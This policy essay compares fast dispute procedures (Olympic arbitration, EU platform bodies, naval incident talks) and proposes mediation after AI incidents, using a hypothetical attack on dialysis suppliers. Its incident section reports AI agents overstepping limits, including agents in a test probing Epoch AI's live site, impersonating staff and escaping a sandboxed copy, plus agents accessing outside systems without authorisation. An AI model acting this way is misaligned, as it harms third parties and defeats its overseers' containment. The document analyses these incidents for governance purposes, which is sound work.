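Ward Hadaway's *Playing by the rules five rings one court* explains that Rule 61 of the Olympic Charter requires everyone who takes part in the Games to bring disputes connected with them only to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). Athletes who refuse cannot compete, so their consent is hardly free. Athletes, teams and sports bodies can all bring cases. The court's *CAS Arbitration Rules Olympic Games* require them to first use any appeals within the sports body concerned, unless those would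 take too long.

The president of the Ad Hoc Division of the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) picks three arbitrators from a special list, and the parties have no say in the choice, according to Chambers. The parties bring their documents and witnesses to a hearing at short notice. Except in unusual cases, the panel must decide within 24 hours of the application, and its decision takes effect immediately (ArbitralWomen, *The CAS Ad Hoc Division*). The decision is normally final, and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court can set it aside only on narrow grounds, such as the denial of a fair hearing.

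The division heard 11 cases at the London Games in 2012 and 28 in Rio in 2016, many of them about Russian athletes after a doping scandal. Panels keep the questions narrow by generally declining to review a referee's judgement unless there is evidence of bad faith. Compliance is seldom a problem because the organisers control the start lists and medals.

### EU bodies for social media disputes

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users take a social media platform to an independent settlement body. They can challenge the removal of a post, the suspension of an account or a platform's refusal to remove something they reported, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. National regulators certify the bodies, which must be free or nearly free for users. A body has 90 days to decide, or 180 if a dispute is very complex.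 Platforms must engage in good faith but do not have to accept the result, and either side can still go to court.

One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. It asks the platform for the disputed material and checks whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform does not send the material within 30 days, the centre may rule in the user's favour by default.

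Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says the centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and issued about 10,300 decisions, which took 65 days on average. The centre made 72% of its decisions by default because it had nothing to review. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could examine. Platforms probably err less often than that overall, because users choose which platform decisions to challenge.

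Suspended users fared worst, with the centre reviewing the relevant material in fewer than 150 of their more than 5,000 eligible cases. The centre says platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide this material. In response to an earlier complaint, YouTube said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube has since begun to send some material.

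The centre also lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions. It can cite individual successes, such as Meta restoring a Czech photographer's picture to Facebook about three months after the complaint. The problem extends to other bodies. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, used 2025 data from several of them and found that platforms' participation and information sharing limited how well the system worked.

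Most users never take a dispute with a platform to out-of-court settlement. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports Commission figures showing that users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' own appeals and won about 30% of the time. The Commission counted just over 1,800 out-of-court cases in the same period.

### Rival navies at the same table

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other at close range, and some collided. The two governments signed an agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972 to prevent such incidents, and it took effect the same day (State Department, *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*, 1972). Its terms include a ban on simulated attacks on the other side's ships.

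The agreement has no judge or mediator. Only the two governments can raise a complaint, which they send through naval attachés (officers posted to each other's capitals) instead of waiting for diplomats to negotiate. Naval delegations also meet at least once a year and can bring photographs, film and ships' logs. Because they meet in private, an officer can admit a mistake without doing so publicly. The agreement sets no deadline for settling a complaint and does not provide for a binding ruling or an appeal.

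The US Navy counted more than 100 incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in the early 1980s. Better relations in the 1970s may explain part of the drop, but relations had soured again by the early 1980s. Twelve NATO countries, including the United States, eventually signed such agreements with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

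In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The two countries' 1972 agreement on incidents at sea covered the high seas and did not settle whether the American ships had a right to be there. The governments agreed on that 19 months later, in September 1989.

### What makes a procedure fast

The table compares four features that might explain speed.

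| Procedure | Advance consent | Neutrals ready to act | Narrow question | Provisional decision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British adjudication | Yes, by statute | Yes, on nominating bodies' panels | Often | Yes | Usually four to six weeks, sometimes longer |
| ICC emergency arbitrator | Yes, by contract | ICC normally finds one in two days | Yes | Yes | About 17 days under the rules |
| Olympic panels | Yes, as a condition of taking part | Yes, on a special list | Yes | No, normally final | 24 hours, with exceptions |
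| Appeals Centre Europe | Platforms must take part but need not comply | Yes, permanent staff | Usually | Not binding at all | 65 days on average |
| Incidents at sea | Yes, by treaty | No neutral | Usually | Not binding at all | No deadline |

These procedures differ in too many ways for the table alone to show which feature matters most, so it is more informative to compare procedures within one institution. Besides its emergency procedure, the ICC offers a "highly expedited" arbitration, with a final award due three months after the first procedural meeting, and an expedited one that allows six months. Both normally use a single arbitrator, as the emergency procedure does. The emergency arbitrator can work in 15 days largely because the order covers only what cannot wait and the tribunal can undo it.

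British adjudication provides further evidence that narrow questions save time. In Nazzini and Godhe's survey, 60% of respondents named complexity as the main influence on how long a case took. The most common type of claim was the "smash and grab", in which a builder demands the full sum it billed because the client missed the deadline for disputing it. The adjudicator in such a case mostly has to check dates and notices, whereas valuing the work might require measurements and expert evidence.

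Advance consent matters because someone who benefits from delay has little reason to agree to a procedure after a dispute begins. But the EU bodies show that a party can agree to take part and still not cooperate. A British adjudicator and Appeals Centre Europe can both rule against a party that withholds evidence, but courts will enforce only the adjudicator's decision. A platform loses little by ignoring the centre, so users wait at least 30 days for evidence that the platform may never send.

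A standing list of neutrals saves time at the start but, judging by the centre's 65-day average, does not prevent delays caused by missing evidence. Being able to appoint someone without both parties' agreement seems more important than having a list. The ICC can appoint an emergency arbitrator in two days because neither party can veto the choice, although either can challenge it afterwards.

The fastest of the five procedures produces final decisions, so a decision does not have to be provisional to be quick. Provisional decisions do make haste more acceptable when a mistake can be reversed, as it usually can when a client has overpaid and is owed money back. An athlete who wrongly missed an Olympic final has no such remedy, because the final cannot be rerun.

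### What speed costs

British courts generally enforce an adjudicator's decision even if it is wrong, because otherwise every losing party would ask a court to decide the dispute again. In a case from 2000, an adjudicator made an arithmetic error and ordered the contractor Bouygues to pay about £208,000 to a subcontractor that actually owed it money. The Court of Appeal held that the decision was still binding, and suspended the payment only because the subcontractor was insolvent and might never have repaid it. More recently, a judge in Liverpool was slightly less strict in *ISG Retail v FK Construction*, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary. The adjudicator had indisputably used the wrong sum in a calculation, and the judge held that the court could take this into account.

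Courts will refuse to enforce a decision if the adjudicator had no authority to decide the dispute or treated a party unfairly. Nazzini and Godhe found 219 reported judgments on enforcement since October 2011, of which 43 refused it entirely and seven in part. Those 50 failures are 23% of the judgments, but the risk for any one decision is much lower because most losers comply without a court case. If there were only 1,000 referrals a year over those twelve and a half years, 50 failures would be 0.4% of the total. The true share is uncertain, since many small cases go to other courts and judges do not publish every decision.

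Challenges to the adjudicator's jurisdiction also take time. The law firm Fenwick Elliott (2026) reports that parties raise them in more than half of the cases that do not settle early, though fewer than a quarter succeed. The deadline can also be unfair to the responding party, which may have only a couple of weeks to answer a claim that took months to prepare.

Emergency arbitration can fail to protect the winning party if the other side disregards the order. In October 2020, an emergency arbitrator in Singapore ordered the Indian company Future Retail to halt the $3.4 billion sale of its business to Reliance, after Amazon objected. Future continued to seek approval for the sale and disputed the order's validity. India's Supreme Court ruled in August 2021 that the order was enforceable, but the dispute continued. Early in 2022, Reliance began taking over hundreds of Future's stores after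 acquiring their leases, and Amazon lost much of what the order was meant to protect.

At the 2024 Paris Olympics, the American gymnast Jordan Chiles won bronze after her coach asked the judges to review her score. A Romanian rival's team complained to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which ruled four days later that the coach had asked four seconds too late. Chiles lost the medal. CAS had sent its first notices to the wrong email addresses, so US officials learned of the case only about a day before the hearing. They later produced a recording that appeared to show the coach had asked in time, but CAS replied that its rules did not allow it to reopen the case. In January 2026 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court sent the dispute back to CAS to consider the recording. If the rules had let the panel consider decisive new evidence for a few days after its decision, it could have corrected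 such an error much sooner, with little loss of speed.

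## The design problems of fast mediation after an AI incident

A mediator can start as soon as the parties agree to talk. That could help after an AI incident, because a developer, a foreign government and a group of victims may have no contact with one another and no court that all of them accept. The hard parts are getting them to talk within hours and protecting people who are not part of the talks.

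### Which disputes suit mediation

| Dispute | What the parties could settle with a mediator | What needs an order or a criminal inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to suspend a model or an account | How long the suspension lasts and how service resumes | Stopping an attack that is still under way |
| Who gets the logs | Which records an expert may see, and where | Preventing deletion, identifying a suspect |
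| Who caused the harm | A joint account of the technical facts | Guilt, or a finding that binds people outside the talks |
| Who pays | Sums, instalments, repairs | Payment by someone who refuses to negotiate |
| What becomes public | Timing, wording, protection of trade secrets | Reports that the law requires |

Mediation is best suited to disputes over payment, because the parties can divide a sum, spread it over time or accept repairs instead of cash. It is least suited to disputes over suspension during an attack, because the attacker gains from every hour of talk. An authority should order the suspension first and leave the terms of the restart to negotiation. However, the order applies only within the authority's jurisdiction. Just Security points out that Indonesia's ban on Grok could not compel action anywhere else.

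Disputes over logs are partly about the cost of searching them. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's cleanup signals a shift to outside oversight* that OpenAI has been spending more than $500,000 a day to review its agents' unauthorised access to outside systems, including Australian government sites, across 50 petabytes of data. A hospital probably couldn't pay for such a search, but a mediator might get both sides to agree to search only the records that mention the hospital's systems.

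The cause of an incident is sometimes a technical fact that an expert can find without negotiation. *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents* (Linford, 2026) reports that a forensic reconstruction traced one agent's escape to a misconfigured server. But similar-looking incidents can have different causes. *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (Robinson, 2026) finds distinct failures of containment, configuration, authorisation and benchmark integrity in the testing incidents at four laboratories. A containment failure suggests that the company that ran the test is responsible, while a configuration error may be a contractor's responsibility.

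The parties may not agree that anything serious happened. Transluce, an AI oversight lab, said that AI agents had made failed hacking attempts on Canada's national archive in May and June 2026. Canada saw no breach, and OpenAI was still reviewing the matter (Constantin, 2026, *AI agents made failed hacking attempts on Canada's national archive*).

The person most to blame for an AI misuse incident is usually absent from the mediation. A mediator can help the developer, the victims and the governments divide the consequences, but the police have to pursue the attacker, and no settlement should promise to withhold evidence from them.

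### How Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs handled theirs

For now, the parties to an AI incident mostly deal with each other directly. After agents in a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, AISI notified GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and worked with it to clean up. AISI also contacted the affected parties and planned an outside review, according to its *Incident Report*.

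The best-documented example involves two small organisations, the evaluation company Trajectory Labs and the research organisation Epoch AI. In October 2026, AI agents that Trajectory was testing began attacking Epoch's website. Nobody set out to harm Epoch, so this was a testing incident rather than misuse. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on both organisations' accounts, Trajectory had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for benchmark answers that did not exist, probed the live site for weaknesses and impersonated Epoch's staff by name. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice went back to the real one. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* divides the episode into three events and says that the agents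 accessed no private data.

Both organisations published their accounts on 13 November. Trajectory described its own failures, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed three minimum standards for the evaluation industry: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

No regulator had required any of this. Neely argues that each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish. That is plausible, and readers can compare the two accounts, which they couldn't do if only the developer published. But Neely concedes that two reports are little evidence and that both organisations had reputational reasons to be open. They also had little to dispute, since no data was stolen and no loss was reported. A hospital whose patients' records had leaked would have lawyers urging it to say nothing until someone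 had paid for the damage.

Two-sided disclosure also leaves out third parties. When OpenAI and Hugging Face published updates on their incident in late July, they revealed that OpenAI's models had accessed accounts on four other services (Gil 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Rogue AI Agent Didn’t Just Hack Hugging Face*). Customers of those services had to rely on whatever the companies chose to publish.

### An attack on hospital suppliers, hour by hour

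Serious misuse would involve patients, money and governments. In a hypothetical case, a company in state A releases an open-weight model, and somebody uses it to attack firms in state B that supply hospitals with dialysis filters. The two states have no agreement about such incidents.

The ordering systems of two suppliers fail at two in the morning (hour 0). Hospitals have a four-day supply of filters, so they will run out at hour 96.

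**Hour 7.** A third supplier goes down. B's computer emergency response team finds a copy of the model on a server that the attackers rented in A. The files match the published version exactly, which identifies the model but not its user, because thousands of people have downloaded it.

At hour 10, the team calls the developer, which cannot recall the model and has no logs. But its engineers know how the model tends to behave during long tasks, and they start helping the suppliers recognise its activity.

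**At hour 16**, B's interior minister blames A's military, citing intelligence she cannot publish. A denies responsibility. The developer's lawyers tell the engineers to stop talking, because B might treat their help as an admission.

**At hour 18**, reporters learn that one supplier kept the names and addresses of people who have dialysis at home. Patients ring their hospitals, which cannot tell them whether the attackers copied the list. Both governments say they would accept a mediator, but they spend 22 hours rejecting each other's candidates.

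At hour 40, they settle on a retired diplomat from state C. She asks what each side can do before the filters run out, and leaves the question of blame aside.

**At hour 46**, the engineers go back to work under a promise that neither B nor the suppliers will use what the engineers say as evidence of fault. A gets a court order requiring the hosting company to preserve the server's records. The mediator could not have arranged this by consent, because the hosting company is not in the talks and might have deleted the records.

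**At hour 52**, the two governments issue a short joint statement saying that the attackers used this model and that nobody has yet identified them. The hospitals tell home patients that their details may have leaked, warn them about fraudulent calls and confirm that treatment continues.

**Hour 90.** Filters arrive from a manufacturer in A, which describes the shipment as humanitarian aid and admits nothing. One supplier is working again.

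The talks produced useful commitments in six hours, after the governments had spent almost four times as long choosing the mediator. If the hospitals had held only two days' stock, the filters would have come too late. The parties have still not settled who pays, and the police have not found the attackers.

### The same attack through a hosted model

If the attackers had used a model that ran on the developer's own computers, the developer could have done much more by itself.

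| | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the model | Impossible once the attackers have a copy | Developer suspends the accounts at about hour 11 |
| Evidence | A rented server, if its records survive | Prompts, timestamps, payments and network addresses |
| Other targets | Unknown until their systems fail | Developer searches its logs and warns them |
| Information for patients | Their details may have leaked | Logs may show whether the model handled the list |
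| Main dispute | Whether the engineers may help | Who may see the customers' conversations |

The developer can suspend accounts without a mediator, though this may not end the attack, because the attackers can switch to an open-weight model within the hour. The dispute over the logs is harder to resolve. Suppose the developer suspends 40 accounts with suspicious links to the attack, and only six belong to the attackers. B wants the records of all 40, but these include the private conversations of 34 innocent customers, and A's privacy law may forbid sending them to a foreign government without a court order.

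A mediator could propose that a neutral expert search the records at the developer's office. The expert would give B the list of targets and the technical warnings immediately, while the names of suspects would go through A's courts. The developer would restore innocent customers' accounts within a fixed time, say 72 hours. A's government would also find it harder to stay out of the dispute, since everybody would know that the evidence was on its territory and that its courts could order the developer to produce it.

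### Why the facts have to come before the money

Suppose the suppliers now claim $30 million from the hosted developer, because it ignored an earlier warning about the same accounts. A trial would cost each side $3 million. The suppliers should accept any offer above their expected winnings minus their costs, and the developer should pay anything up to its expected loss plus its costs. A settlement is therefore possible when

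(*p* − *q*) × 30 < 3 + 3

Here *p* is the suppliers' estimate of their chance of winning and *q* is the developer's estimate of the same chance. The two estimates have to be less than 20 percentage points apart.

The suppliers claim $30 million from the developer, and a trial would cost each side $3 million. At first the suppliers put their chance of winning at 70%, and the developer puts it at 20%. The suppliers want at least $18 million (0.7 × 30 − 3) and the developer will pay at most $9 million (0.2 × 30 + 3), so no mediator can find a figure that both prefer to a trial. Then a neutral expert reports that the developer did receive the warning, but that the attackers had a second way in. The suppliers lower their estimate to 50% and the developer raises its own to 40%. The suppliers' minimum is then $12 million and the developer's maximum is $15 million, so they can settle in between.

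Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. But this approach has limits, since the gap might have stayed at 50 points if the expert had found nothing conclusive.

### Consent and a neutral both states accept

In the constructed case, advance consent could have saved most of the 22 hours. States could agree beforehand to start talks within a few hours of a request, and governments could require the same promise from developers that sell them AI services. Refusing to attend would then at least break a commitment. But a state that expects to be accused has little reason to sign, and one that has signed can attend and stall. A developer that publishes open weights may sell nothing to any government, in which case the requirement would not apply to it.

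States have agreed on mediators in worse circumstances. After Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in 1979, Algeria mediated because Tehran trusted it and Washington could work with it. Settling on a mediator took months, so states need to choose one before an AI incident happens. Each year, every state could strike names from a long list, and an outside official would appoint someone from the remaining names. Finding independent technical expertise is harder than finding a mediator of an acceptable nationality. A diplomat will depend on technical advisers, and many people who understand frontier models have worked for the few companies that build them or taken their funding. Using two advisers with different ties would help, though they might disagree.

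### Secret evidence and uncertain attribution

Developers want to protect trade secrets and their customers' privacy, and private dispute services have procedures for this. Abbott and Garrie, who helped create the AI rules of JAMS, a large American provider of mediators and arbitrators, explain that experts examine AI systems in a controlled environment to reduce the risk of leaks. The JAMS standard protective order limits protected material to people such as the parties, their lawyers, experts, witnesses and the mediator (Ballard Spahr (2024)). The list omits police, regulators and victims who are not parties, and anyone not on the list can see the material only after notice to the other side. The order would need a public-safety exception before anyone used it for a misuse incident. Wider access is possible, since OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues read its agents' records.

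Intelligence is harder to share. B's minister could show her evidence to the mediator alone, but A could not answer an accusation it had not seen. British courts deal with this by appointing special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent a party in closed hearings but normally cannot discuss the secret material with that party. This is an awkward compromise even within one country, and few intelligence agencies would reveal a source to a foreign diplomat.

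Preserving records and repairing suppliers' systems make sense whoever attacked, so an inquiry into blame can run separately. This happened in 1904, after Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Britain prepared for war, but the two governments agreed to refer the question of blame to five admirals, one from each side and three from other countries. The admirals reported in February 1905 that no torpedo boats had been there, in language that spared the Russian commander's honour, and Russia paid £66,000 in compensation.

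However, everyone knew whose ships had fired, whereas an inquiry into an AI incident may never identify who was responsible. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* include an October 2026 case of apparent agent activity in which both the model and its operator remain unknown. A neutral statement that nobody has established responsibility also benefits a guilty state, so the parties should say when they will revisit it.

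### Unequal power and absent victims

The supplier in the bargaining example could hold out for $12 million only if it could afford to wait for a trial. If it would go bankrupt within a year, it might take $4 million, and the developer, if it knew this, would offer little more. A strictly neutral mediator will help them settle quickly at that unfair figure.

Victims also lack evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) calls proof of negligence an "impossible burden" when the relevant design and training choices are hidden inside developers' laboratories. The institute, an advocacy group, wants strict liability, under which victims need not prove negligence. This would strengthen their position in any negotiation, but they would still have to link the harm to a particular model, which few victims of a voice-cloning scam can do. It could also make developers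 of open-weight models pay for harm caused by anyone who downloads them.

*AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability for harm caused by AI agents with two alternatives: immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits, and no-fault compensation, which pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. A no-fault fund suits emergencies because it would let the dialysis supplier survive until the main dispute ends. But it weakens the incentive to prevent harm if careful and careless developers contribute the same amount. A better first step may be a smaller fund, paid for by frontier developers, that gives victims a lawyer, a technical expert and an emergency loan.

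Money would not solve the problem of who speaks for the patients. When Algeria's mediation freed the 52 remaining American hostages in January 1981, the agreement barred them from suing Iran, and Congress did not create a compensation fund for them until 2015. Governments under pressure will trade away other people's claims, so a settlement should bind only those who accept it. An independent representative should also see the confidential material and speak for patients in the talks. However, a developer that may still face thousands of lawsuits will pay less to settle. Patients also disagree with each other, since some want a full public account and others mainly want their names kept out of it.

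### State immunity and enforcement

Victims generally cannot sue a foreign government, even over an attack on computers in their own country. In 2017 a US appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's claim that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the alleged wrong had taken place abroad. In 2022, however, the High Court in London let a dissident's spyware claim against Saudi Arabia go ahead. Mediation avoids the question of immunity, since a state can agree to pay without accepting that any court could make it do so. A state could also waive immunity in advance for certain claims, but hardly any would do so for espionage, and a victim who won a judgment might still find no property that a court may seize.

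A party may break a settlement after signing it. The Singapore Convention on Mediation, in force since 2020, lets courts enforce commercial settlements across borders, but it excludes consumer disputes, and a state that joins can exempt settlements to which it is itself a party. It is safest to have the money in place before anyone signs. In 1981 Iran agreed to put $1 billion of its assets into an account that paid successful American claimants, and the United States could insist on this because it had frozen those assets. B probably holds nothing of A's that it could use in the same way, though a developer that wants to keep selling in B might agree to a deposit. If the settlement includes promises about future behaviour, such as better monitoring, someone needs to inspect the developer a few months later.

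### Settlements that hide lessons

General Motors confidentially settled lawsuits over a faulty ignition switch before it recalled the cars in 2014. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. A confidential settlement after an AI incident could similarly leave other hospitals exposed to an attack that the parties already understand.

A 1990 Florida law makes any agreement void to the extent that it conceals a public hazard. An AI mediation scheme could copy this rule, send the technical findings to regulators at once and publish a summary within a month, while keeping settlement amounts private. The parties would then be more guarded in the talks, and their lawyers would make the summary as uninformative as they could. Having the neutral expert write the summary, and letting the parties correct factual errors, would probably make it more useful, but some developers would refuse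 to take part.

### What people have proposed

Very few proposals exist for mediating AI incidents. The most direct is JAMS's *AI-on-AI Incidents*, which uses the OpenAI–Hugging Face case as its example. JAMS argues that litigation deals with what has already happened, while companies whose systems can reach into each other's mainly need to prevent the next incident. It proposes joint technical sessions with neutral experts to produce an account of events that both sides trust, without putting trade secrets on the public record. The companies would then make enforceable commitments on testing and on notifying each other. They would also arrange in advance for legitimate defenders to use capable models during an attack, without the restrictions that apply to ordinary customers.

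JAMS sells mediation, so it has an interest in the idea, but it accepts that mediation cannot replace forensic investigation, mandatory reports to regulators or the rights of absent third parties. It gives no timetable and no example of an AI incident resolved this way. The case it describes is also easier than most misuse cases, because both parties were known companies that wanted to keep working in the same industry.

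Other proposals mention disputes more briefly, and mostly favour adjudication or a treaty. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends the World Trade Organization's binding dispute settlement as a model. The United States exposed a well-known flaw in that model by blocking appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, the body could no longer hear cases. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives its top grade to countries that have arrangements for dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement, but this grade does not provide a procedure for resolving disputes. Tech Policy Press' *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* would give a new international organisation a crisis response mechanism for misaligned AI, but not for misuse.

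*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, gives a state five days to answer a request for clarification. This is half the limit in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the paper suggests that even five days may be too long. In the dialysis case, A could have waited until hour 120 to reply, a day after the filters ran out. The treaty's council could hold closed technical sessions, recommend a solution, help the sides start talking (known as "good offices") or encourage them to go to the International Court of Justice.

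### A standing body, a roster or a clause

| | Standing body | Roster of neutrals | Clause in a contract or treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start | Hours, with staff on duty | Hours to days | Depends on whom the clause names |
| Who can use it | Members, and others if its rules allow | Anyone who agrees | Only those who signed |
| Cost between crises | High | Low | Almost none |
| Main weakness | Rivals may distrust its hosts | Nobody has to use it | Victims have usually signed nothing |

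A standing body for mediation in general already exists. Thirty-three countries, mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, founded the International Organization for Mediation (IOMed) in Hong Kong in May 2025 (CMS's *Thirty-three countries sign Convention to launch the International Organization for Mediation*). It began work that October, less than two months after its convention entered into force (Wolters Kluwer's *The IOMed Convention*). By August 2026 it had 46 signatories, 16 of them full parties, and had settled its first maritime dispute. Its secretary-general gave only limited details, citing confidentiality (The Standard's *HK mediation body sets sights on space economy*, 2026).

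IOMed shows that states can set up such a body quickly, but it would not suit many AI incidents. The United States was not among its founders and would be unlikely to trust a Chinese-hosted body with evidence about American models. IOMed takes disputes between a state and a foreign company only if they concern commerce or investment and both sides consent, so a supplier that accuses a government of attacking its computers would probably not qualify.

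Rosters are cheaper, and private ones already exist. JAMS introduced AI rules in June 2024 under which it proposes arbitrators with experience of AI disputes, so that the parties don't have to spend weeks teaching them the basics. But a roster doesn't help a party whose opponent refuses to take part.

Parties can consent to mediation in advance by agreeing to a clause that provides for it. Abbott and Garrie recommend writing dispute procedures into AI agreements, which would work well between a developer and the businesses that deploy its models. But the dialysis suppliers had no agreement with the developer or A, so the most practical arrangement for them is a clause between the two states that names a roster of mediators and an official who must appoint one from it within, say, six hours. This would cost very little until someone needed it. A permanent AI mediation body seems hard to justify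 until there are enough serious incidents to keep its staff in practice.

### The case against mediation in grave incidents

If the dialysis patients had died, many people would find it offensive for a diplomat to help the parties bargain. Killing is a matter for the public, and a private settlement can look like putting a price on the deaths. Talks also give a guilty party time to destroy evidence, and they put attacker and victim on an equal footing. A developer might prefer a quiet payment to a public inquiry that would force it to change its product. These objections are strong enough to rule out mediating guilt, criminal penalties or whether an investigation takes place.

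They are weaker against talks on practical help. In July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion, Turkey and the United Nations brokered a deal that let Ukraine export grain through the Black Sea. Nobody had to settle who was to blame for the war, and ships carried nearly 33 million tonnes of food before Russia withdrew from the deal a year later. In the dialysis case, the equivalent talks would cover the engineers' help and the shipment of filters. Prosecutors could carry on during the talks, and the court order to preserve the server's records would stop anyone from using the talks to delete them.
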